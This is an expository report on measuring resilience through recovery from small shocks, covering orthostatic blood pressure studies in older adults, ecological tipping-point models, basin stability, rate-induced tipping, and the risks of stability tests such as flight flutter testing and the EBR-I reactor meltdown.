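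TILDA data also link this test to deaths. At the start of the study, 4,336 participants with an average age of 61.5 lay down for about ten minutes and then stood for two, while a finger cuff measured their blood pressure at each heartbeat. Over about 12 years, 422 died. The analysts reduced the blood pressure curves to a few typical patterns and scored each person on each pattern. One pattern combined high pressure before standing with slow recovery from about 30 to 70 seconds after standing up. Each standard deviation increase in the score for this pattern was associated with a 13% higher death rate (95% confidence interval 2% to 24%), after adjustment for frailty, existing disease, smoking and other factors.

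This is a small effect for an individual. If an average participant had a 9.7% chance of dying within the 12 years, someone one standard deviation worse would have about a 10.9% chance. The evidence is also not very strong, because the analysts tested 11 patterns of blood pressure, heart rate and blood volume per heartbeat. If the patterns were independent and none of them mattered, there would still be a 43% chance that at least one would reach the usual significance level.

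Resting blood pressure did not predict death by itself, which suggests that the recovery part of the pattern matters. The standard clinical measure, orthostatic hypotension, also predicted death poorly. Doctors diagnose it if systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) falls by at least 20 mmHg on standing, or diastolic pressure (the lower one) by at least 10. The analysts applied this cut-off at six times in the first minute, and only the result at 40 seconds predicted death from any cause.

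An upper-arm cuff is probably too slow to measure how blood pressure recovers after standing. *Orthostatic blood pressure recovery associates with physical performance* used continuous measurement in 168 geriatric outpatients. Recovery between 30 and 60 seconds was associated with frailty and with falls in the previous year, but not with cognition. Mol, Blom and colleagues (2022), in *Orthostatic Blood Pressure Recovery Measured Using a Sphygmomanometer*, took ordinary cuff readings from 635 outpatients one and three minutes after standing and found no association. They suspect the timing of the readings, and arithmetic supports this. One minute after a drop of 40 mmHg, a person with a relaxation time of 15 seconds is 0.7 mmHg below normal and a person with a relaxation time of 30 seconds is 5.4 mmHg below, a difference that a single cuff reading can easily miss.

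Blood pressure recovery after standing up is easier to link to past falls than to future ones. *Beat-to-Beat Blood Pressure Monitoring and Orthostatic Hypotension-Related Falls in Two Cohorts of Older Adults* (2025) reports that in one small group, people who had fallen before didn't regain their normal systolic pressure within three minutes of standing up from lying down, while the others did. In a second group, responses to standing up from a chair had no significant association with falls during follow-up. Standing up from a chair is a milder challenge, so the two results don't contradict each other. But people who have fallen may also move less afterwards and lose fitness, in which case the fall would have caused the slow recovery. Arbieto Alvarez, Hertneck and colleagues (2026), in *Orthostatic blood pressure fluctuations and risk of falls in community-dwelling older adults*, call the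 literature on blood pressure and falls controversial.

The size of the pressure change, which measures resistance rather than recovery, may still matter for some people. MIMS's *Change in supine-to-standing SBP predicts mortality in females* (2026) reports that a study of 2,121 apparently healthy adults linked the change in systolic pressure on standing to mortality in women.

### When fast or stable isn't healthy

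The choice of state variable affects how a response should be interpreted. Heart rate rises after standing to protect blood pressure, so a healthy response is a high peak followed by a quick fall, and a small rise is not a sign of resilience. In TILDA, a pattern with a higher starting rate, a higher peak and a lower rate after 30 seconds was associated with 22% fewer deaths from circulatory disease per standard deviation.

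The same problem affects passive monitoring. Radboudumc's *Towards the real time monitoring of patient resilience* describes a study of 121 geriatric inpatients who wore sensors. Patients whose physical activity varied more tended to be less frail, the opposite of what we would expect from critical slowing down. The body regulates blood pressure to keep it steady, but a healthy person's activity should vary as she walks, rests and climbs stairs.

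Even more surprisingly, older hospital patients lived longer if their C-reactive protein, a substance in the blood that rises during inflammation, fell more slowly afterwards. *Slower Decline in C-Reactive Protein after an Inflammatory Insult Is Associated with Longer Survival in Older Hospitalised Patients* timed how long the protein took to halve and corrected for the highest level reached, so a difference in the size of the shock is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the study included only patients who survived their hospital stay. If slow recovery kills some weak patients early, the slow recoverers who remain are unusually strong in other ways. Similarly, in the drought example, the surviving sites looked more resilient than the whole region had been.

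### One organ or the whole person

Slow recovery in one part of the body can have a local cause. Duggan, Knight and Romero-Ortuno (2023), in *Relationship between sarcopenia and orthostatic blood pressure recovery in older falls clinic attendees*, found that people with sarcopenia (loss of muscle) regained blood pressure more slowly between 10 and 20 seconds after standing. Weak leg muscles pump less blood back to the heart, which would explain the slower recovery without a general loss of resilience.

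These tests are far too short to reveal the slowest recovery rate of the whole body, although in theory almost any shock eventually reveals it if the parts of the body affect one another. If there is a whole-body imbalance that takes two weeks to shrink to 37% of its initial size, it shrinks by about 0.01% during two minutes of standing. Blood pressure can return to normal within minutes, long before such an imbalance has gone.

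Testing several systems is safer than relying on one. The Study of Physical Resilience in Aging, or SPRING, does this in older adults who are about to have a knee replacement, start dialysis or receive a bone marrow transplant. The design is particularly good because each person faces a small stressor and then a large one on a known date, so researchers can check whether the response to the first predicts recovery from the second.

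The pilot analysis used heart-rate recordings, cortisol levels through the day and a hormone injection that makes the adrenal glands release cortisol. The analysts combined the results from 79 people into a few scores, which differed strongly between the three patient groups and also varied with frailty and self-rated health. The analysis covered only measurements taken before the operations and treatments, so it doesn't show whether the scores predict recovery. Its measure of recovery from the injection is also crude, because it divides cortisol after 60 minutes by cortisol before the injection, and a low ratio can mean either a quick return to baseline or a weak initial response. *Characterization of Dynamic Adaptation to Stressors Using Multisystem Stimulus–Response Data* (Bandeen-Roche, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to the study's second phase.

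### Recovery times from repeated blood counts

In *Longitudinal analysis of blood markers reveals progressive loss of resilience and predicts human lifespan limit* (2021), Pyrkov, Avchaciov and colleagues estimated recovery times for the whole body without deliberately perturbing anyone. They used deaths in a large American health survey to build a formula that turns a blood count into a mortality risk score. They applied it to 1,082 customers of a Russian diagnostics company, each of whom had 10 to 20 blood counts over about three years. After removing people with very high scores, they analysed the remaining 407, who were aged 40 to 90.

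In each age group, the autocorrelation of the score decayed roughly exponentially as the time between blood tests increased. The decay time rose from about two weeks at age 40 to more than eight weeks at 90. Step counts from phones showed a similar pattern. *Deep longitudinal phenotyping of wearable sensor data reveals independent markers of longevity, stress, and resilience*, a related analysis of Fitbit users, also found that the recovery rate fell approximately linearly with age.

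Pyrkov and colleagues extrapolated the lines and found that the recovery rate would reach zero between the ages of 110 and 170, and the variance of the score would become infinite between 120 and 150. They interpret this as an absolute limit on human lifespan.

That conclusion goes well beyond the data, which end at age 90. The choice of scaling law matters as much here as in the grazing model. A straight line through the rounded recovery rates, 1/2 per week at age 40 and 1/8 per week at 90, reaches zero at about 107. If the limit were a fold, the line should go through the squares of the rates instead, which puts zero at about 93, and people have lived past both ages.

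The lengthening recovery times are better supported, but they depend on the usual assumption that the disturbances are short. People who have their blood counted every few months often have a medical reason, and the researchers had no information on diagnoses. If illnesses last longer in old age, the score will stay high for longer even if the body still recovers from a brief shock as quickly as before. A small deliberate challenge at each age could distinguish longer illnesses from slower recovery, but it would have to disturb the blood count itself, and none of these studies did that.

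### Risk without a tipping point

In *Slowing Down of Recovery as Generic Risk Marker for Acute Severity Transitions in Chronic Diseases*, Olde Rikkert, Dakos and colleagues (2016) applied critical slowing down to asthma, irregular heartbeat, migraine, epilepsy and depression. They reviewed evidence that blood pressure, heart rate, mood and breathing recover more slowly when a transition is near, and hypothesized that this slowing could be used to assess the risk of attacks and even death. In *Quantifying resilience of humans and other animals*, Scheffer, Bolhuis and colleagues (2018) argue that wearable sensors make it practical to measure recovery, because they record many "micro-recoveries" from the small disturbances of daily life.

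A tipping point is plausible for epilepsy, because a seizure starts suddenly and differs clearly from the state between seizures. It is less obvious for frailty, which often develops gradually, or for death, which has many causes. Slow recovery can raise the risk of harm even in a system with only one stable state.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that standing up lowers a woman's blood pressure by 40 mmHg, and that she is dizzy while it is more than 20 mmHg below normal. If the gap closes exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per second, she is dizzy for about 7 seconds each time she stands; at 0.05 per second, she is dizzy for about 14. If she stands 55 times a day, the slower recovery raises her daily total from about 6 minutes to almost 13, and her risk of falling may roughly double. Slow recovery predicts falls in this example because it prolongs each period of danger. There is no tipping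 point, since her blood pressure would return to normal after a drop of any size.

Age can produce an association between slow recovery and death even if recovery has no effect on survival. Adult death rates double about every eight years, so they rise roughly 76-fold between 40 and 90, while the recovery times reported by Pyrkov and colleagues rise fourfold. In a sample of mixed ages, almost anything that slows with age will predict death. The TILDA analysis avoided most of this problem by comparing people of the same age, so its modest 13% is a more realistic guide than a comparison of young and old people.

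To show that someone is approaching a tipping point, researchers would need to test the same person repeatedly as her condition changed and see her recovery rate fall towards zero. They would also need evidence of a second state, such as patients who stay disabled after the illness that disabled them has gone, because recovery can slow before a smooth decline as well. A doctor who only wants to know which patients are at higher risk does not need this evidence, as long as the test predicts their outcomes.

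### What a test adds to a frailty score

In *Rerouting Geriatric Medicine by Complementing Static Frailty Measures With Dynamic Resilience Indicators of Recovery Potential*, Olde Rikkert and Melis (2019) counted more than 50 static frailty scales but no dynamic measure of resilience that was ready for use. They want dynamic tests to help decide who should have demanding operations or cancer treatment, because these could push a patient with little resilience into an irreversible decline.

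A challenge test could help if it distinguishes between patients with the same frailty score. The June 2026 review *Frailty syndrome in older adults* describes frailty and resilience as related but distinct, since a frail person may recover well from a particular illness and someone who isn't frail may recover badly.

TILDA gives some support for this, because slow blood-pressure recovery still predicted death after adjustment for frailty. But the adjustment used only three frailty groups, based on a list of 32 health problems, so someone with four problems was in the same prefrail group as someone with seven. Differences in frailty within each group could therefore explain part of the effect. The full model was fairly good at distinguishing people who died from those who survived (its AUC ranged from 0.91 at age 67 to 0.76 at 87), but it also used smoking, existing disease and other information,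 so these figures don't show how much the standing test contributed.

Surgeons need a more direct comparison, which SPRING's design makes possible. Researchers would predict each patient's recovery from age, type of operation and frailty score, then add the challenge results and measure how much the predictions improve in patients whose data weren't used to build the model. If 75-year-olds with slow cortisol and blood-pressure recovery do worse after a knee replacement than others of the same age and frailty score, the test is useful to surgeons, whether or not any of the patients were near a tipping point.

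## What recovery from small shocks cannot show

A patient who recovers quickly from a small challenge may still do badly after an operation. Two valleys that are equally steep near the floor have the same recovery rate λ, even if one is ten times as wide.

### Two valleys with the same floor

Suppose a system's deviation x from its stable state follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\lambda x\left(1 - \frac{x}{a}\right)$$

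The stable state is at x = 0 and the ridge is at x = a. Close to zero the bracket is almost exactly 1, so the recovery rate is λ whatever the value of a. With λ = 1, a shock of size x₀ shrinks to a tenth of its size in a time of

$$t = \ln 10 + \ln\frac{1 - x_0/(10a)}{1 - x_0/a}$$

The table compares a narrow valley, with its ridge at a = 1, and a wide one, with its ridge at a = 10.

| Size of shock | Time to shrink tenfold, ridge at 1 | Time to shrink tenfold, ridge at 10 |
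|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.35 | 2.31 |
| 0.2 | 2.51 | 2.32 |
| 0.4 | 2.77 | 2.34 |
| 0.6 | 3.16 | 2.36 |
| 0.9 | 4.51 | 2.39 |
| 1.5 | Never returns | 2.45 |

After the smallest shock, the two systems' recovery times differ by less than 2%, a difference few experiments could detect. An experimenter who applied only that shock would call the systems equally resilient, although one can withstand a shock ten times as large as the other can.

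An experimenter can tell the two valleys apart by applying a series of increasingly large shocks. In the narrow valley, each larger shock takes noticeably longer to shrink, while in the wide valley the time hardly changes. Comparing tests over time requires shocks of equal size, as described earlier, but here the experimenter varies the size to measure its effect.

She can even estimate where the ridge is without reaching it. Just after a shock, the gap closes at a relative rate of λ(1 − x/a), which falls linearly with the size of the shock and reaches zero at the ridge. In the narrow valley, shocks of 0.2 and 0.4 give rates of 0.8 and 0.6, and a line through them reaches zero at 1. In the wide valley, the rates are 0.98 and 0.96. If each of these were off by up to 1%, the ridge could be anywhere beyond about 5, which still shows that it is far away.

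This also works reasonably well in the grazing model, where the restoring force has a different shape. At a grazing rate of c = 2.3, cuts of 0.5 and 1.0 units of biomass put the ridge about 3.5 units below the stable state. The true distance is 3.7. (The larger the cuts, the better the estimate and the greater the danger that one of them goes over the ridge.)

### When recovery rate and basin size part ways

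In *Slow Recovery from Perturbations as a Generic Indicator*, van Nes and Scheffer (2007) offer a reply to the two-valley example. A manager usually follows one system as one control parameter changes, and then λ and the size of the basin usually shrink together. They plotted λ against basin size, measured as the distance to the unstable equilibrium, in four of their models, including the grazing model. In the first yeast experiment, Dai and colleagues found that populations near the tipping point both recovered more slowly and were more vulnerable, which supports this reply.

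The reply doesn't apply to comparisons between different systems, and it can fail when several conditions change at once, as the later yeast study found. It can also fail when only one control parameter changes in a single system, if that parameter moves the ridge without changing the valley floor.

Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, give a simple model of such a case, based on the Amazon. Trees draw water from the soil and release it into the air, which brings more rain. If forest cover C is above a critical level, the forest grows at a rate r and dies at a rate m. Below that level growth stops and all the trees eventually die:

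$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \begin{cases} r(1-C)C - mC & \text{if } C > C_{\text{crit}} \\ -mC & \text{if } C < C_{\text{crit}} \end{cases}$$

The forest settles at C = 1 − m/r and its recovery rate is r − m. A drier climate raises the critical cover but changes neither r nor m. With r = 1 and m = 0.2, for example, the forest covers 80% of the land and recovers at a rate of 0.8. If the critical cover is 20%, the forest can lose up to three quarters of its trees and regrow. If drought raises the critical cover to 60%, the forest can lose only up to a quarter, but its recovery rate is still 0.8.

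Progressively larger shocks would not help here either. Above the critical level, the forest recovers from a cut of size d at a relative rate of 0.8 − d, so a straight line fitted to several tests would reach zero at d = 0.8, or bare ground. The experimenter would conclude that the forest could survive almost any loss. Smaller shocks can be used to estimate the critical level only if the restoring force weakens gradually as the system approaches it.

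Wissel's proof that recovery must slow near a threshold doesn't cover this model, because the equation jumps at the critical level. Real forests probably respond less abruptly, and a smooth version of the model would show slowing, though perhaps only very close to the tipping point. But Menck and colleagues note that the same effects can occur in a damped, driven pendulum, whose equation has no jump.

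Van Nes and Scheffer also acknowledge thresholds called global bifurcations, which a change in an equilibrium's recovery rate does not reveal. Morr and colleagues simulated an example with predators and prey. When the minimum density that the prey need to grow rises to 0.398, the steady state gives way to a regular cycle. At about 0.423, the cycle touches the edge of its basin of attraction and disappears, and the predators die out. Recovery slows before the shift to a cycle, which does neither species much harm, but the recovery rate of the old steady state is unrelated to the cycle's disappearance.

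### Shocks and noise that tip a stable system

A large shock can still hit a system that recovers quickly from small ones. In the yeast experiments, a day of high salt wiped out populations kept at about half the dilution factor of the tipping point. The recovery rate does not measure how often such shocks occur, so estimating the risk also requires a record of past disturbances.

Small random disturbances can also push a system over the ridge if enough of them happen to act in the same direction. This is noise-induced tipping, and it needs no change in the control parameter. For the two-valley equation with white noise of strength σ, a standard approximation known as Kramers' formula gives the average time until this happens:

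$$T \approx \frac{2\pi}{\lambda}\, e^{\lambda a^2/(3\sigma^2)}$$

The average wait before tipping depends on the recovery rate, but even more on the width of the basin, because the exponent contains a². In the narrow valley, the wait is about 26,000 relaxation times when σ = 0.2 and about 1,300 when σ = 0.25. The wide valley has the same recovery rate, but a system in it would practically never tip at either noise level.

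A small-shock test would give λ = 1 in all these cases. Accordingly, Proverbio and colleagues' monograph on biological networks lists the recovery rate and the escape rate as separate indicators. Passive monitoring can help estimate the noise strength σ from λ and the variance of the fluctuations, but the experimenter still needs to know where the ridge is.

### Conditions that change too fast

Sometimes a change in conditions is harmless if slow but causes a collapse if fast. In this process, called rate-induced tipping, the stable state moves faster than the system can follow, and the system ends up on the wrong side of the boundary between recovery and collapse. Van der Bolt and van Nes (2021), in *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems*, simulated this with a model of cyanobacteria that shade one another from bright light.

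The light on an initially thin culture rose at a constant rate from 100 to 800 micromoles per square metre per second. The culture grew dense enough to protect itself when the light rose by 50.104 units per day, but collapsed when it rose by 50.105. Both increases took about 14 days, and neither passed a bifurcation.

The model's equations explain the collapse. The culture starts at 6.2 grams per cubic metre. At 800 units of light, the healthy state is at about 21.8 grams and the ridge is at about 11.6. A slow increase gives the culture time to grow past 11.6 grams before the light reaches full strength. After a fast increase, the culture is still below the ridge and collapses, even though no shock has reduced its density.

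Pulse tests at constant light would show no problem. The same equations give a recovery rate of 0.08 per day at 100 units of light, 0.19 at 400 and 0.13 at 800. As the light slowly increases, the culture always recovers faster than it did at the start, so the tests would suggest that more light makes the culture safer.

Van der Bolt and van Nes also tried temporary increases in light. Even when the light rose almost instantly, it had to stay high for about 112 days to cause a collapse. The culture has only one stable state at the original light level, so it would eventually recover, but very slowly. They add that nobody had yet observed rate-induced tipping in a real ecosystem, partly because it is hard to show that a change's speed, rather than its size, was responsible.

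Passive indicators have trouble with such cases too. In simulations from *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026), autocorrelation and variance rose both in runs that tipped and in runs that didn't. A better sign of danger is how far the system lags behind the stable state for its present conditions. The paper introduces an indicator that responds to this lag, and it separated the two groups better. In an Atlantic circulation model, though, it rose abruptly only near the tipping threshold.

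An experimenter with copies of the system can look for this weakness directly with a press test, which no series of small pulses can replace. She changes the conditions suddenly on one copy and gradually on another, then checks whether both end up in the same state. If only the first collapses, the system can't survive a change that fast.

### A threshold in a variable nobody disturbed

A system with several variables can have a wide basin in one direction and a narrow one in another. Suppose two variables follow the two-valley equation independently, both with λ = 1, but the first has its ridge at 10 and the second at 0.2. An experimenter who disturbs only the first could apply shocks of 0.05, 0.9 and 5 and see full recovery each time. A shock of 0.3 to the second would still cause a collapse.

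Testing the slowest variable wouldn't solve this, since both recover equally fast from small shocks. Menck and colleagues say that one cannot identify the one direction in which to measure the basin's width in a system with many variables, so they propose shocking the system in many random directions.

Researchers can also test a power grid one node at a time. *Ambient Forcing* (2022) describes single-node basin stability, in which only the variables at one node start away from their normal operating values. Repeating the test for each node can show which ones are dangerous to disturb. But a storm may hit several nodes at once, and a grid that survives every single-node shock may not survive a combination of them.

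### Measuring the whole basin

Basin stability is the probability that a system returns to its stable state after a random shock, which may be large. Menck and colleagues introduced it in 2013. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, set out the procedure:

1. Draw N random starting states from a distribution that reflects which shocks are likely.
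2. Run the system from each one until it is clear where it settles.
3. Count the M runs that return to the original state.
4. Estimate basin stability as M/N.

The standard error of the basin stability estimate is √(S(1 − S)/N), where S is the true basin stability and N is the number of runs. With 500 runs it is at most about 0.022, regardless of the number of variables.

In the grazing model, suppose a drought removes a random share of the vegetation, with every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. Basin stability then equals the largest share the vegetation can lose and still recover, which falls from 0.73 at c = 2.0 to 0.37 at 2.5 and 0.09 at 2.6. If droughts never remove more than 30%, basin stability is still 1 at c = 2.5, and 0.29 at 2.6. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of shocks, and someone who left out the large ones would get no warning until shortly before the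 fold at 2.604.

Menck and colleagues applied the method to simulated networks of 100 oscillators that can run in step, roughly as generators in a power grid must. They started with regular networks, with each oscillator connected to its nearest neighbours, and rewired more and more connections at random. As the wiring became more random, a standard measure based on small deviations improved. This measure describes how easily a network can keep its synchronous state stable at all, not how fast it recovers. But basin stability fell exponentially, so the networks that scored best on the small-deviation measure were the worst at recovering from large deviations.

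Basin stability is less suited to rare failures. If one shock in 1,000 causes a collapse, there is a 61% chance that 500 runs will all return. Estimating that failure rate to within 10% takes about 100,000 runs. Small failure rates matter because shocks repeat. A system with a basin stability of 0.99 has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 shocks. According to *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017), multiplying probabilities this way is valid if the shocks are far enough apart that the state after each one is roughly independent of the last.

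Morr and colleagues compare basin stability with several related measures. The table shows these measures for the two valleys, for shocks equally likely to have any size from 0 to 2. A system counts as recovered once it is within 0.05 of its stable state.

| Measure | Ridge at 1 | Ridge at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 1 | 1 |
| Minimal critical shock (the smallest that causes a collapse) | 1 | None in this range |
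| Maximal non-critical shock (the largest that it survives) | 1 | 2 |
| Basin stability | 0.50 | 1 |
| Finite-time basin stability (share recovered by time 3) | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Median time to recover, collapses excluded | 2.94 | 3.10 |

The minimal critical shock corresponds to ecological resilience as defined at the start. Finite-time basin stability is useful when a long interruption is almost as bad as a collapse. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* proposes a similar measure that accounts for how the system returns.

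The median recovery time ranks the two valleys in the wrong order because it leaves out the shocks that destroyed the narrow one. Morr and colleagues found a similar effect in a model of the Atlantic circulation, where the median recovery time rose as the circulation approached collapse, then fell sharply just before it. They suggest that it fell because the shrinking basin had lost the starting points from which recovery took longest.

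Measures of the whole basin can also fail to warn of a collapse. In the predator–prey model, the basin was still large when the cycle came close to its edge, so basin stability stayed well above zero until the cycle touched the edge, then dropped straight to zero.

### The cost of mapping a basin

Estimating basin stability requires many runs from chosen starting states, and some will end in collapse. Researchers therefore need either a reliable model or a real system they can copy or reset.

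Morr and colleagues used 100,000 starting states at each value of the control parameter. Their predator–prey example covers 34 values, so it takes 3.4 million simulations of a model with only two variables. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020), which studies climate tipping points that can trigger one another, needed several billion simulations.

Adding variables increases the computation needed for some measures much more than for others. Estimating basin stability takes no extra runs, although each run may take longer. Finding the minimal critical shock means searching the whole space for the nearest point on the basin's boundary. With ten trial values per variable, that search takes 100 runs for two variables and 10 billion for ten.

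Rounding errors can also send a simulation run to the wrong state. Schultz and colleagues tested this on a pendulum whose basins have fractal boundaries, which look equally intricate at any magnification. Changing the numerical precision changed where individual runs ended, but hardly changed the estimated basin stability. In a system with riddled basins, where every point of one basin has pieces of another arbitrarily close to it, the estimate changed by up to 50%. They recommend repeating the estimate at lower precision and checking that the difference is smaller than the sampling error.

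No model is needed if the system can be reset. If a group of software agents has a relaxation time of one minute and each trial lasts ten minutes, 500 trials take about 83 hours in sequence, or 100 minutes on 50 copies. The trials measure the basin of the copies, so they miss any threshold that depends on customers or outside services.

If nobody can reset a system, a long enough record of natural shocks can replace the trials. *Estimating nonlinear stability from time series data* (2021) describes how to estimate basin stability this way without a model. The shocks must be large enough to push the system into different basins, and the gaps between them must be much longer than the system takes to settle. A forest with a relaxation time of five years and one large shock every 50 years would need 25,000 years to provide 500 trials.

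## When the test itself could cause the collapse

Mapping a basin destroys some of the systems tested. A recovery test is supposed to avoid that by using small shocks, but collapse is harder to avoid near a tipping point, because the edge of the basin moves closer to the stable state while natural fluctuations grow. A shock large enough to stand out from the fluctuations may then be large enough to cause a collapse.

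### How small a safe pulse becomes

The simplest equation with a fold shows how quickly the room for a test runs out. (The calculations in this part and the next two are this report's own.)

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \mu - x^2 + \text{noise of strength } \sigma$$

The stable state is at √μ and the ridge is at −√μ. In these units, the recovery rate λ and the distance to the ridge are both 2√μ. As before, the fluctuations have a standard deviation of about σ/√(2λ).

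If λ falls to a quarter, the ridge is four times as close and the fluctuations are twice as large. A ridge that was 40 standard deviations away is then only five away. A pulse of k standard deviations stays inside the basin only while

$$\frac{k\sigma}{\sqrt{2\lambda}} < \lambda \qquad\Leftrightarrow\qquad \lambda^3 > \frac{k^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

By Kramers' formula, the average time until noise alone tips this system is (2π/λ)·exp(λ³/3σ²). At the point where the pulse just reaches the ridge, this becomes

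$$T \approx \frac{2\pi}{\lambda}\,e^{k^2/6}$$

The last column of the table applies a stricter limit, at which the pulse covers only half the distance to the ridge.

| Pulse size, in standard deviations | Remaining lifetime when the pulse reaches the ridge, in relaxation times | Remaining lifetime when it reaches halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 400 | 110 million |
| 10 | 110 million | Practically unlimited |

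A pulse of ten standard deviations can destroy a system that would otherwise have lasted almost indefinitely, while a pulse of three does so only when noise would soon have tipped the system anyway. In the grazing model with σ = 0.05 and time in days, the ten-deviation pulse becomes fatal when the recovery rate λ has fallen to about 0.10 per day, at which point the vegetation would otherwise have survived for about three million years. The three-deviation pulse becomes fatal at 0.045 per day, when the vegetation has less than two years left on average.

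Kramers' formula assumes that escapes are rare, so it is rough for small k. For k = 3, an exact calculation gives about 32 relaxation times, including the collapse itself, instead of 28.

A pulse that leaves the system inside its basin can still cause a collapse, because noise can carry the system the rest of the way. Suppose the ridge is six standard deviations away and the experimenter applies a pulse of three. The chance of a collapse is about 5% if she picks a random moment and about 1% if she waits until the system is at its normal level, which is an easy precaution. But by the earlier estimate, she needs about 27 such pulses to measure λ to within 10%, and at random moments that many pulses would have about a 75% chance of causing a collapse. Passive monitoring reaches the same precision in 200 relaxation times, during which noise has about an 8% chance of tipping the system.

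When the ridge is ten deviations away, a pulse of five deviations has only about a 0.1% risk of causing collapse. So when the ridge is much closer than that, it is safer to stop the pulses and just monitor than to use weaker ones.

The pulse also has to be small enough for the return to be roughly exponential, and this limit tightens too. Nazé (2026), in *A self-consistent criterion for the range of validity of weakly driven processes*, derives a similar limit for physical systems in contact with a heat bath. The largest disturbance to which the response stays proportional depends on the natural fluctuations, and it shrinks to zero at a critical point. (The disturbance there is a change in a control parameter, so the result carries over to pulses only by analogy.)

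### Pulses that add up

Pulses that are harmless one at a time can cause a collapse together. If each pulse covers a fraction f of the distance to the ridge, the shortest interval at which the system can keep up, ignoring noise, is

$$\Delta t_{\min} = \frac{4}{\lambda}\,\text{artanh}(f)$$

The shortest interval between pulses that avoids collapse is 0.4 relaxation times for pulses that push the system a tenth of the way to the ridge, and 2.2 for pulses that push it halfway. At shorter intervals, the system regains less than each pulse takes away, so each recovery starts closer to the ridge until the system crosses it.

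A fixed schedule can cross this limit as conditions worsen. Suppose an operator applies a pulse that goes a quarter of the way to the ridge every five relaxation times, which is safe. Conditions then worsen until λ has fallen by 53%. The same pulse now goes 53% of the way to the ridge, and the same interval lasts only 2.35 relaxation times. The shortest safe interval is 2.37, so the tests will cause a collapse. The earlier rule of waiting for full recovery before the next pulse prevents this.

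### Safer ways to apply a shock

The experimenter can push the system away from the ridge, which in the grazing model means adding vegetation instead of removing it. The restoring force gets stronger in that direction, so the system recovers faster from a large upward pulse and seems more stable than it is. Using two upward pulses of different sizes corrects for this. At a grazing rate of c = 2.3, adding 0.5 units of biomass gives an initial recovery rate of 0.38, and adding 1.0 gives 0.43. Extending a line through these rates back to a pulse of zero gives 0.33, which is the true λ.

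Extending the line further, to a recovery rate of zero, gives an estimate of where the ridge is. The estimate is 3.4 units below the stable state, and the true distance is 3.7. This is about as accurate as the estimate from cutting biomass, and it doesn't require moving the vegetation towards the ridge. However, it requires very precise rates. If the two rates were wrong by 5% in opposite directions, the estimated distance could be anything from 1.5 to 24 units. An upward push also can't detect a threshold with an abrupt edge, like the one in the Amazon model, and it isn't safe if there is another ridge on that side.

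Another option is to shock only a small part of the system, although the damage can spread, as it did from some clearings in simulations by van de Leemput and colleagues. As grazing increased in those simulations, the recovery rate after a clearing of fixed size always fell before clearings of that size caused a collapse or failed to recover. If conditions change little between tests, a drop in the recovery rate from repeated clearings of the same size could therefore signal that the test is becoming dangerous and should stop. It also helps to monitor the damaged area, because close to the tipping point the total biomass in the landscape can keep falling for a while after the clearing, even if it eventually recovers.

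Many small pulses can replace a large one, but halving the pulse size requires four times as many pulses for the same precision, with a full recovery between them. Each recovery takes longer near a tipping point, so conditions may change before the series is complete.

If copies of the system are available, the experimenter can apply the risky shocks to them instead, provided they resemble the original in whatever determines its stability. If only the original is available, the experimenter should at least shrink the pulse in proportion to the recovery rate λ. Near a fold, this keeps the pulse at the same fraction of the distance to the ridge.

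### Raising the stakes in steps

Aircraft engineers have used a test similar to the recovery test since the 1930s. Above a certain speed, the air can feed energy into a vibrating wing or tail faster than the structure can dissipate it. This is called flutter, and it can break the structure. Airspeed is the control parameter, and the damping of the vibration corresponds to the recovery rate. In a flutter test, the crew shakes the aircraft at one speed, measures how the structure responds, and then flies slightly faster.

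*A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) dates the first formal flutter test to 1935, when the German engineer von Schlippe shook an aircraft with a rotating unbalanced weight and plotted the size of the vibration against airspeed. The method worked on several aircraft until a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed in 1938. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives records that the structure failed during an overspeed test and that one of the three crew members died. Kehoe says the probable causes were weak shaking equipment and poor measurement. If so, the test was dangerous because the shaking was too weak to reveal how close the aircraft was to flutter as the crew kept raising the speed.

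Later tests ran into the same trade-off. Engineers testing the B-58 bomber found that they had to shake it at least three to four times as hard as ordinary turbulence did. In two other cases, gentle pulses made an aircraft look safer than it was. In a 1950s test, rudder pulses caused no trouble, but small rockets set off flutter at a speed 5 knots lower. In 1986, a light aircraft passed a test that relied on control pulses and turbulence, then shook violently on a later flight in rough weather.

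Increasing the speed in steps works if damping falls gradually. On a KC-135 with modified wingtips, damping fell as speed rose, and the engineers judged it unsafe to continue and stopped in time. Kehoe doubts that the same procedure would catch a sudden loss of damping between two test speeds. He calls the acceleration from one test speed to the next the most critical part, because engineers then watch the raw signals without calculating the damping. Small steps also take many tests. The F-14 fighter needed 489 rounds of shaking.

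Because λ follows a square-root law near a fold, a stopping rule can easily trigger too late. If the fold is ten equal steps away, λ is still 32% of its original value after nine of them. An experimenter who planned to stop at 30% would take the tenth step and cause the collapse. A 50% threshold would stop her after the eighth step. A better rule is to update the estimate of the tipping point after every test, using the line through λ², and never to move more than half the estimated remaining distance. She should also set a limit in advance on how long a recovery may take.

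### Reactors destroyed by tests

On 29 November 1955, a stability test melted part of the core of EBR-I, an experimental nuclear reactor in Idaho. The researchers wanted to understand why its chain reaction sped up under some conditions as the core got hotter. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Imagining the Worst* (2024), they shut off the coolant flow and disconnected the automatic shutdown mechanisms. They planned to stop the reactor themselves when it reached 1,500 kilowatts or when the fission rate was doubling every second. When it reached that point, an assistant misunderstood the instruction and used a slow control rod instead of a fast one. Kittel, Novick and Buchanan estimate in *The EBR-I Meltdown* that 40% to 50% of the core melted.

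EBR-I is a clear case of a test causing the failure it was investigating, although the researchers applied a sustained disturbance and did not time a recovery. The plan had a stopping rule, but it left almost no time to act. When the fission rate doubles every second, a three-second delay multiplies it by eight. A stopping rule therefore has to allow for the time it takes to notice the signal and respond, and the operator should test the response beforehand. Disconnecting the automatic protection also removed the only safeguard that didn't depend on people understanding each other.

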